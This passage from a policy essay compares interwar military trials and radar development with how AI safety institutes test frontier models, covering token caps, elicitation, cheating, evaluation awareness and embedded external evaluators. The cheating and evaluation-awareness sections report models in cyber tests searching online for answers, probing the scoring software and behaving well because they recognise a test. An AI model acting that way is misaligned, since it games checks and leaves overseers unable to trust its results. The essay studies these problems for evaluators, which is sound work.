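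The Navy's supporters could be just as uncritical of test conditions that favoured their case. Time's *Direct Hits* reports that a later board concluded the bomber was not a serious menace, partly because anti-aircraft guns had hit cloth targets in 75 per cent of trials. The targets were smaller than a bomber, which made them harder to hit, but an aircraft was towing them at 4,500 feet and they could not dodge.

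Before the bombing trials, officers from both services tried to agree on methods. In Naval History and Heritage Command's *Minutes of the Pre-Bombing Conferences*, a Captain Johnson warns that without a uniform doctrine for scouting, they might run the trials one day for the Army and the next for the Navy. The officers agreed on bomb sizes and rules of attack, but they do not seem to have agreed on what result would count against the battleship, so each service could decide that afterwards.

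### The British tank exercise of 1934

Umpires can affect the result of an exercise as much as the choice of target affects a bombing trial. In September 1934 the British army tried out a mobile force under George Lindsay, one of its senior advocates of armour. The force combined Percy Hobart's new tank brigade with motorised infantry and was to raid deep behind the opposing side and return. John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercise, gave it a long approach and little choice of route, and his umpires' rulings slowed it further. The raid failed, and many officers took this as evidence against large armoured formations. Lindsay soon left for a post in India.

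The familiar story of unfair umpires calls for some caution because much of it comes from Basil Liddell Hart, who was hardly neutral. Burnett-Stuart had supervised the army's experimental mechanised force in 1927 and was not hostile to tanks, but he seems to have wanted to restore the infantry's confidence after several years in which the tanks had done well. Lindsay and Hobart also disagreed about the plan, and their staff had little practice working together. The raid could have failed because of the rules, the commanders or the idea itself, and a single exercise could not show which. The US Navy could return to a disputed result in the next year's Fleet Problem, but the British army does not seem to have given a similar force the same task under different rules.

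### AISI's first methods

AISI has had the same kind of problem with test conditions, but it has been able to repeat its tests. In early 2024, its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* listed techniques that included sets of questions a program could score. That May, AISI published results for five models. On more than 600 questions about chemistry and biology, most of the models did about as well as people with doctorates. The best models solved over half of 83 hacking challenges meant for school pupils, but struggled with 12 meant for university students.

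AISI also tested three of the models as agents. Two completed between 20 and 40 per cent of the tasks that an expert would finish within an hour, but neither completed any of the longer tasks. Each attempt ended when the agent succeeded or reached its token limit, which was 300,000 for short tasks and 10 million for long ones. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and testers use them as a measure of computing.

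By September, AISI's staff had found several ways a question test could mislead them. Human experts were too slow and expensive to mark every open-ended answer, so AISI used another model as the marker. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, explain that experts typically marked 50 answers from each substantially new model to check that the automatic marker still agreed with them. When AISI paid people a fee per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some gave short wrong answers to anything that looked hard, which would make a model look better than it deserved by comparison. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also tuned their prompts separately for each model, because a method that helped one model might not help another.

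AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, described three tiers of testing to deal with the shortage of time before a release. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, staff would do more work by hand, and the most serious cases would get several weeks of expert probing and possibly studies with human volunteers. AISI recognised that a quick test may miss an ability, and that nobody would then run the slower tests that would have found it.

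The same post described preregistration. Before AISI's staff received a model, they wrote and approved the methods and a draft report, including the kinds of headline claim they expected to make. This would have helped in 1921, since it makes people commit to how they will interpret the evidence before they know which side it supports. AISI also admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out a model's full capabilities.

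### Common methods and transcripts

Elicitation still depended largely on each team's own habits. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes how staff spent two months standardising it across the institute. The protocol gave researchers a checklist covering baselines, pilot studies and prompt design, and required them to report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. AISI cited research in which elicitation techniques improved a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With effects that large, a measured difference between two models might be due to how the teams testing them carried out elicitation.

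In October AISI examined its agents' behaviour in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on nine models, an average of ten attempts per model at each task. One agent refused the task in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's filter for policy violations in 30 per cent. Several gave up quickly on hard problems, and two used their tools in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to use one in every turn.

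A pass rate counts all of these as failures. Suppose a filter stops 30 per cent of an agent's attempts and the agent solves half of the rest. The agent's pass rate is 35 per cent, but it would succeed half the time for a criminal who got round the filter. Since this study, AISI has increasingly read transcripts alongside its pass rates, to distinguish tasks a model cannot do from those it refused or that a fault in the test stopped it completing.

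### Larger computing budgets

A cap on tokens keeps a test affordable and makes models easier to compare. The cap does little harm if a model that has failed after a million tokens would also fail after ten million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this used to be roughly true. Agents lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so with a bigger budget they mostly took longer to fail. This began to change with models released from November 2025 onwards. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

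So the old cap had been reasonable, and it became misleading because the models changed while the cap stayed the same.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, gives figures that show how much the cap can matter. It uses a measure called the 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds four times in five. These are its approximate horizons for hacking tasks:

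| | Cap of 2.5 million tokens | Cap of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The frontier at the time | 2 hours | 14 hours |

The first row shows the same model in both columns. Suppose a developer's safety framework called for stronger safeguards at a horizon of two hours. The model would be at a third of that threshold with the lower cap and at twice the threshold with the higher one.

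The token cap also affects forecasts. Going from 40 minutes to 4 hours is a sixfold increase, or a little over two and a half doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. An institute that relied on that estimate would expect a four-hour model in about a year, even though it already had one. This extrapolation is rough because the doubling rate also depends on the cap. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

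More computing raises scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the computing budgets that testers typically use with much larger ones on several public tests. Scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. On HealthBench, a medical test, they rose by 0.3 points. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a great deal between models. METR (2026) concludes that a plain score is good enough where extra spending hardly changes it, and that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

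McFadyen and her colleagues also let the models answer many times, and counted an attempt as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told each time whether it was correct, but only 9 when it was not told. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but much less so for questions that nobody can yet answer. A test that provides it can therefore overstate what a model would do in practice, just as a tight cap understates it.

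AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how the results change with the budget. It is also trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. Money is not yet the main obstacle for hacking tests. The average attempt at the 50-million-token cap cost about $10, so ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $7,000 per model. The change still took time to spread. AISI seems to have published its 4.7-month estimate, which used the old cap, in May 2026, two months after warning that modest caps understated what models could do. It had some reason to keep that cap, because measuring a trend requires results that are comparable with earlier ones.

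### Cheating

Undetected cheating makes a model look stronger, whereas a tight cap makes it look weaker. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task, or doing something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another model to find the attempts and it probably missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

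Some models looked for solutions online, and others probed the software that ran the test. AISI had set up one task wrongly, making it impossible to solve, and the model kept trying until it set off a security alert at the institute.

When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before the institute publishes a capability result. They believe that undetected cheating has not inflated any of these results, but they cannot be certain. In guidance from December 2025, the American institute had asked other evaluators to make similar checks (NIST, 2025). Checking takes time, presumably more when larger budgets produce longer transcripts. In the worst case, cheating leaves testers with no result at all. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's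 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A run in which a model cheated may still contain useful evidence. Mitchell also went past an agreed limit to sink the *Ostfriesland*, but the ship did sink. A model that gets into the scoring software has shown some skill at hacking, though not the skill the task was meant to measure. Testers would lose that information if they deleted the run.

### Evaluation awareness

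Unlike a ship, a model may behave differently because it is in a trial. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, staff put an open-source agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

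This matters most when testers want to know how a model will choose to behave. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would do something harmful in ordinary use. Testers give it an opportunity to do so, and it behaves well. Harmless models always pass this test, and it catches nine out of ten harmful models that do not recognise it as a test. If the model could not tell that it was being tested, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 1 per cent. Now suppose that a harmful model would recognise the test 80 per cent of the time and always behave well when it did. It would then pass 82 per cent of the time, and the same good behaviour would lower the chance that the model is harmful only from 10 per cent to about 8.

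Bad behaviour is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour, but it can also be ambiguous, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation might do things that it would not do to real people.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network NAAIMES, warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so, and treats measuring this unspoken recognition as an open research problem. It advises evaluators to report any awareness that a model does express and to discuss how it might affect the result.

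Testers can try to make a test resemble ordinary use more closely, but realism has its own risks. AISI deliberately left the open internet connected for realism in the cyber test that led to its July 2026 incident.

### The network's first guidance

The network's document, completed in July 2026, is the closest thing safety institutes have to a shared written doctrine. It grew out of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where members reached what NIST (2026) called a preliminary consensus. The document offers non-binding advice to outside evaluators.

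Evaluators should check that a test measures what they mean it to measure, and they should mark every model's answers in the same way. They need not use identical prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. How far to standardise depends on the purpose of the test.

For elicitation, the guidance recommends dividing the questions into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators explore with a handful, tune their prompts on perhaps 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Otherwise their prompts may work only on the questions used for tuning, which the guidance calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to keep full transcripts, record every setting, state their uncertainty and check automated grading against human grading.

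Experienced testers would find little of this new. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had described separate sets of questions and checks on automatic markers almost two years earlier. The document is more valuable as an agreement, because a result from Kenya or Japan will be easier to compare with a British one if both institutes tested in the same way.

The guidance leaves out the most contested kinds of test: tests of agents (although it says many of its practices apply to them), attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so of the five parts of evaluation practice, it deals mainly with test conditions and hardly at all with what the scores mean or what should follow from them. Nor does it say whether running a test with less computing counts as good practice, which is a serious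 gap for smaller institutes given AISI's findings about budgets. AISI expects the network to turn to agents next.

### How far measurement can drive revision

Between 2024 and the middle of 2026, AISI changed its tests, its elicitation and how it interpreted its results, without a public disaster forcing it to. The change in budgets is the clearest case. Staff raised a cap, saw scores rise, and changed their standard practice. No minister seems to have demanded it, and the institute was working with an outside company, not competing with one. None of the four schools of military innovation predicts this very well. It looks more like how the Naval War College changed its landing times after Reeves's trials on the *Langley*.

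It probably helped that the change threatened nobody. A larger token budget costs a few dollars more per attempt and puts no team out of work. The result of the 1921 trial could have moved ships, money and a branch of aviation from one service to another, so each side had reason to look for faults in the other's evidence. There were many to find because of the conditions in which the trial was held. AISI has yet to publish a finding that would require it to close a team or give up one of its main kinds of test.

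Measurement also corrects only the errors somebody thinks to look for. AISI learned about the effect of budgets by varying them, and about refusals by reading transcripts. Evaluation awareness is harder to measure because testers cannot easily vary whether the model believes the situation is real.

A better measurement does not settle what to do about the result. AISI can report that a model's horizon is four hours rather than 40 minutes, but it cannot make a developer change the threshold in its safety framework, and no public record shows a developer doing so because of the findings about budgets. If a threshold does not specify a budget, a developer could cite the capped score while a critic cites the uncapped one, and both scores would be accurate for the same model.

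## Outside authority: ministers, scientists and independent examiners

Armed forces between the wars, like AISI, did not always have the authority to decide what to do about their test results. Officers ran the trials, but ministers controlled the money and occasionally overruled the officers. Outsiders probably influenced British air defence more than they did any other interwar reform, though scholars disagree about how much credit they deserve.

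### The Tizard Committee and Daventry

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the Cabinet, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". In the air exercises of summer 1934, many attacking bombers reached London without meeting a fighter. Britain's best early warning came from concrete "sound mirrors" on the coast, which picked up engine noise from perhaps 10 or 15 miles away.

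That summer A. P. Rowe, a junior scientist at the Air Ministry, read its files on air defence and found very little science in them. He warned his superiors that Britain would probably lose any war that began in the next ten years unless scientists found a new way to help. His chief, Harry Wimperis, proposed a small committee of outside scientists. Henry Tizard, the rector of Imperial College, chaired it, and the other outside members were the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett. The committee first met in January 1935.

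Wimperis had already asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio research station, whether a radio beam could disable a pilot. Watson-Watt turned the question into a calculation for his assistant Arnold Wilkins, asking how much radio power it would take to heat eight pints of water by a few degrees from several kilometres away. Wilkins found that no transmitter could produce nearly enough. But he knew that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals, and he calculated that a bomber would reflect enough energy for a receiver to detect.

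Hugh Dowding, the air marshal in charge of the RAF's research, would not pay for development based on a calculation alone. So on 26 February 1935, Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe set up a receiver in a field near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry while a Heyford bomber flew back and forth. The bomber's wings were about 23 metres across, close to half the transmitter's 49-metre wavelength, and metal of that length reflects such waves strongly. The receiver cancelled the direct signal from the transmitter so that any reflection would show up on its own. The three men tracked the bomber's reflection for about eight miles.

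The demonstration did not show how far away the bomber was. To measure distance, the team needed a transmitter that sent short pulses, so that they could time the echoes. But Dowding had asked only whether an aircraft reflected enough energy to be detected. Unlike the bombing trials of 1921, this demonstration would inform a spending decision, and the Treasury soon released about £12,000.

### Lindemann's advice

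Winston Churchill, then out of office, thought the committee was too slow. In the summer of 1935 he persuaded the government to add his scientific adviser, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, to the committee. Lindemann wanted more work on detecting the heat of aircraft engines and on small mines that would hang from parachutes in the path of bombers.

Both proposals had serious weaknesses. Cloud absorbs infrared radiation, so a heat detector would have failed in much of Britain's weather. The defenders would have to know a formation's course and height before they could put mines in front of it, and finding these was the problem radar was supposed to solve. Lindemann kept pressing his case and took his disagreements to Churchill, who raised them in a more senior committee. Hill and Blackett resigned in July 1936. The air minister, Lord Swinton, then re-formed the committee without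 Lindemann and gave a seat to Edward Appleton, an expert on radio.

C. P. Snow's lectures *Science and Government* (1961) made the quarrel famous and portrayed Lindemann as the man who nearly deprived Britain of radar. That portrayal is probably unfair, because Lindemann supported radar, and Watson-Watt used him to reach Churchill with complaints about official delays. He did do harm by making a small committee spend its time on weaker ideas. The RAF finally tried the mines against German bombers in the winter of 1940–41, when Churchill was prime minister, and had almost no success.

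Tizard also made mistakes. In June 1940 he doubted that German bombers were navigating by radio beams. The beams were real, and Lindemann helped bring the evidence to Churchill. A minister could not have been sure of good advice simply by choosing the right scientist.

### The Biggin Hill trials

Radar could detect approaching bombers, but fighters still had to find them. Tizard started work on this problem before the radar stations were ready. At his suggestion, the RAF began practising interceptions in August 1936 with fighters at Biggin Hill, south of London. Ground controllers received the bombers' approximate positions, much as they later would from radar, and directed the fighters by radio.

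At first the controllers tried to calculate an exact course, but this took too long. Tizard suggested a simpler method, which became known as the "Tizzy angle". The controller drew a line between the fighters and the bombers and measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course. He then sent the fighters off at the same angle to the line, on the same side, so the two courses and the line formed a triangle with two equal sides.

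Suppose the bombers are 30 miles from the fighters and their course makes an angle of 40 degrees with the line between the two groups. Both groups would have to fly about 19.6 miles to the point where their courses cross (15 ÷ cos 40°). At 180 miles an hour, both would arrive in about six and a half minutes. Faster fighters would arrive early and could wait. If the bombers turned, the controller drew a new triangle.

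By 1937 controllers were regularly bringing fighters within sight of bombers in daylight. A scientist devised the method, but he needed a squadron and officers willing to fly the same exercise many times to test it.

### Dowding's reporting and control system

Dowding took over the new Fighter Command in July 1936 and built its reporting and control system around radar. By 1940 a warning passed through these steps:

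1. Coastal radar stations measured the distance and direction of approaching aircraft and telephoned the figures to Fighter Command's headquarters, north-west of London.
2. Staff in a "filter room" compared reports from different stations and removed duplicates and mistakes.
3. The headquarters passed the resulting tracks to regional groups, whose commanders chose which squadrons to send.
4. Controllers in smaller areas, called sectors, directed those squadrons by radio.
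5. Once the bombers had crossed the coast, behind the radar stations, volunteers in the Observer Corps followed them by sight and sound.

A bomber flying at 180 miles an hour covers three miles a minute, so a report that took four minutes to reach a controller would be 12 miles out of date. Even an excellent radar set would have been little use with a slow telephone system. The RAF had to correct the system through practice. In exercises in 1938, overlapping radar stations reported conflicting positions for the same aircraft, and Fighter Command introduced the filter room to solve this problem.

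Much of the air defence system that used radar was older than radar. In 1917 and 1918, Major-General Edward Ashmore defended London with observers, telephone lines and a central room where staff plotted raids on a large map. The RAF kept parts of this organisation after the war.

### The 1937 decision to favour fighters

RAF leaders still believed in strategic bombing, and their plan of October 1937 called for 90 squadrons of bombers and 38 of fighters. Thomas Inskip, a lawyer whom Baldwin had appointed to coordinate defence, was reviewing the cost of rearmament. In December he argued that in the first weeks of a war the RAF needed only to keep Germany from winning, after which Britain could draw on its greater resources. Fighters suited this purpose and cost much less than bombers.

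The air staff objected, but the Cabinet supported Inskip. The November 1938 plan included 85 bomber squadrons and 50 fighter squadrons, and ministers gave the fighters priority in production. So the RAF kept most of its planned bomber force but had to wait longer for it.

### Germany's radar

Germany's radar technology was at least as advanced as Britain's. Its Freya set was mobile and used a shorter wavelength than the British coastal stations, and its Würzburg set was accurate enough to aim guns. But the navy, which wanted radar for its ships, did much of the early work and shared little with the air force. The air force expected to fight short wars over other countries and relied heavily on anti-aircraft guns to defend Germany. Nobody with Dowding's authority was responsible for connecting radar to the fighters.

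On 18 December 1939 a German Freya radar detected, at a distance of about 70 miles, 22 British Wellington bombers approaching the German coast. The officers who received the first warning did not believe it, and the fighters took off late but still shot down 12 of the bombers. This success gave the German air force little reason to think its arrangements were inadequate. It began building a connected system of radar and night fighters in 1940, after British bombers had started to attack German cities.

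Britain also had stronger reasons to build such a system. London was close to the coast and within reach of enemy airfields, and British leaders had expected massive bombing for years. A scientist like Tizard might therefore have found nobody in Germany willing to give him a squadron.

### Who changed British air defence

Fighter Command is Posen's best case of ministers forcing reform, and the decision of December 1937 supports him. Dowding's career also supports Posen, because in 1937 the RAF passed over Dowding, its leading advocate of air defence, and chose Cyril Newall as its professional head.

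Rosen replies that air defence already had backers inside the air force. Ashmore's system gave them something to build on, and Dowding, an air marshal, had authority over research before most ministers had heard of radar. In June 1936, eighteen months before Inskip's review, the Air Ministry ordered 600 Hurricanes and 310 Spitfires, the fighters that later won the Battle of Britain. Ministers could not have favoured modern fighters in 1937 if the RAF had not already been developing them.

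The committee is harder to assign to either theory. Rowe and Wimperis were civilians, but they worked in the air force's own ministry, and they acted before any minister asked them to. Inskip's motives also fit Posen's theory imperfectly, since he wanted to save money as well as respond to Germany.

Rosen therefore seems to explain better how the system came to work, since ministers could not have invented the filter room. Posen seems to explain better why it had so many fighters to direct, because ministers could change that number quickly.

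### Political direction of safety institutes

When the science minister, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute in February 2025, he said it would concentrate on serious security risks, not bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick broke more sharply with earlier policy when he renamed the American institute that June. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and told the institute to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones.

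Like Inskip's decision, both of these changed what the organisation worked on but left its staff to decide how. They affected which risks the institutes test for and, in the American case, which models they test. Neither minister told testers how many tokens to allow or how to read a transcript. AISI also kept working on loss of control, as its sandbagging game showed ten months after the institute was renamed.

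Politicians can also decide whether an institute gets to test a model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI regained access after 17 days. In a written answer on 3 December, *USA: Anthropic* (UK Parliament, 2026), Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He did not say which models, or how long AISI had to test each one.

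Outsiders sometimes get less than seventeen days with a model before its release. AISI could have had excellent methods that September and still had nothing new to test.

The American government has gone further with models already on the market. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a government order. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, reports that officials worried about jailbreaking, in which users get round a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic considered the risk minimal. The two sides disagreed about how to interpret evidence, and the government's interpretation prevailed because it had the power to enforce it, which does not show that the interpretation was right.

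### Legal powers over testing

The law gives governments in Europe, California and Britain very different powers over how developers test their models.

| Authority | What it can require | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Information, access to a model for its own evaluation, and changes to a model or its withdrawal | Mostly the developer, unless the Commission runs an evaluation |
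| California | A published safety framework, compliance with it, and reports of serious incidents | The developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | AISI, on models that developers agree to share |

The Commission has the strongest powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who can ask for access to the source code as well as the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore choose a test and insist on running it. It does not yet seem to have published an evaluation that made a developer change its own tests.

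Most developers meet the Act's requirements by following a code of practice, which asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't define the term, and they propose three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its output. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings and much more documentation. At the highest, they can examine everything inside the model and retrain it. A company could plausibly call any of these levels appropriate, depending on the model and its risks.

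California's law, SB 53, gives developers more freedom. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose their evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

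A developer can comply with SB 53 by following its own framework, even if that framework is undemanding. The law can still change practice indirectly, because a company that has to explain publicly why it weakened a threshold may decide to keep the old one. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

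Britain has no equivalent law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but in mid-November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the system as relying on the companies' goodwill. AISI often knows enough to persuade a developer to change a test, but it can do nothing more if the developer refuses.

### Examiners inside companies

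In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before release, and Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss what a model does inside the company before release, including the behaviour behind that summer's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

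Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal.

| Examiner | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
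| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Subject to OpenAI's rules on review and disclosure |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Its own report, with redactions and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

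METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment and office space. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot block the evaluators' conclusions.

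OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides any request for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

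NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Both are right, and the agreements are also better than OpenAI's earlier practice. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

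### Redactions and the Commons committee

METR's first detailed findings from Anthropic since the October announcement show how much redactions can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

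Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) summarises METR's central finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. She said the withheld details could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

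White's reason is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could speed up the race that worries METR. It is a weaker reason for refusing to share a confidential copy. The Tizard Committee also worked in secret, but its results went to ministers who could act on them.

### Whether examiners can change a test

Embedded examiners have no power to order changes. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors can legally require changes. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, METR has too few staff, and the two organisations are too close. METR itself has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes part of the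 same criticism, warning that the arrangements may achieve little if findings do not influence companies' decisions.

Gyges is right about authority, but he may underestimate what reviewers can achieve without it. The clearest public case of outsiders changing how a developer runs a dangerous-capability test involves gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. Before the release, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the test, and OpenAI changed the retraining method in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

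Examiners can also challenge how a company interprets its results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. No public record yet shows whether Anthropic changed its threshold or its interpretation of its results because of the review.

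Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends clear escalation routes like this, as well as continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot falls well short of that, and a company could easily promise to fix a test after the examiners have left.

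### Whether outsiders know enough

Developers could object, with some justification, that outsiders lack the knowledge to choose good tests. OpenAI had outsiders review its gpt-oss tests rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the necessary equipment and skills. Even a distinguished expert can press for the wrong work, as Lindemann did.

But the companies' own restrictions cause part of the outsiders' ignorance, so it is circular for a company to give them a week with a model and then complain that they don't understand it. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with little access are more likely to miss dangerous abilities, and that better informed evaluators can find blind spots in a developer's tests.

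Outsiders also do not need to be right every time if somebody can test their proposals quickly and easily. Dowding could ask for a trial with a bomber and a receiver instead of judging Wilkins's mathematics. An AI company could likewise try an examiner's proposed test on an older model whose faults it already knows, or on a model in which its staff have planted a fault. If the test misses the fault, the company has lost only a few days. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes, which cites TechCrunch.

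Tizard, Hill and Blackett had all served in the First World War and then built careers outside the armed forces. They understood the problem, and they could resign, as Hill and Blackett did, without losing their livelihoods. People who know an AI company well without depending on it are harder to find, because many of those who understand the newest models have worked for the companies that make them, or may want to.

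## External shocks

An external shock is an event or sudden threat from outside an organisation's routine that discredits its present practice. An organisation may leave a fault unfixed when outside examiners point it out, but fix it after a disaster. Officers and historians often claim that armed forces learn more from defeat than from victory, and Posen lists failure among the few things that make a service change its doctrine. The usual evidence for the claim about defeat is a comparison of the German and British armies after the First World War. Germany lost and began a large study of the war about a year later, while Britain won and did not appoint a committee on the war's lessons until 1932.

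### Seeckt's committees

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and banned tanks, military aircraft and the general staff. In the autumn of 1919 Hans von Seeckt took over the office that quietly replaced the general staff. On 1 December he ordered a study of the war, to be written while memories of the battlefield were fresh and experienced officers still held leading posts.

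Murray's figure of fifty-seven committees matches James Corum's *The Roots of Blitzkrieg* (1992), which includes subcommittees in the total. Corum counts more than 400 participating officers, about a tenth of the number the treaty allowed. The army published the results in a manual, *Leadership and Battle with Combined Arms*, in two parts in 1921 and 1923. The manual covers tanks and aircraft that the army could not legally own, and calls for junior leaders to use their own judgement.

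Defeat only partly explains this effort. Most German officers did not think their tactics had failed. The army had already rewritten its methods of attack and defence in 1917 and 1918, and many officers blamed the defeat on politicians and revolutionaries at home. The committees therefore refined recent practice more than they overturned it. The Treaty of Versailles probably mattered as much as the defeat, because it forced Seeckt to rebuild the army and let him choose which officers to keep.

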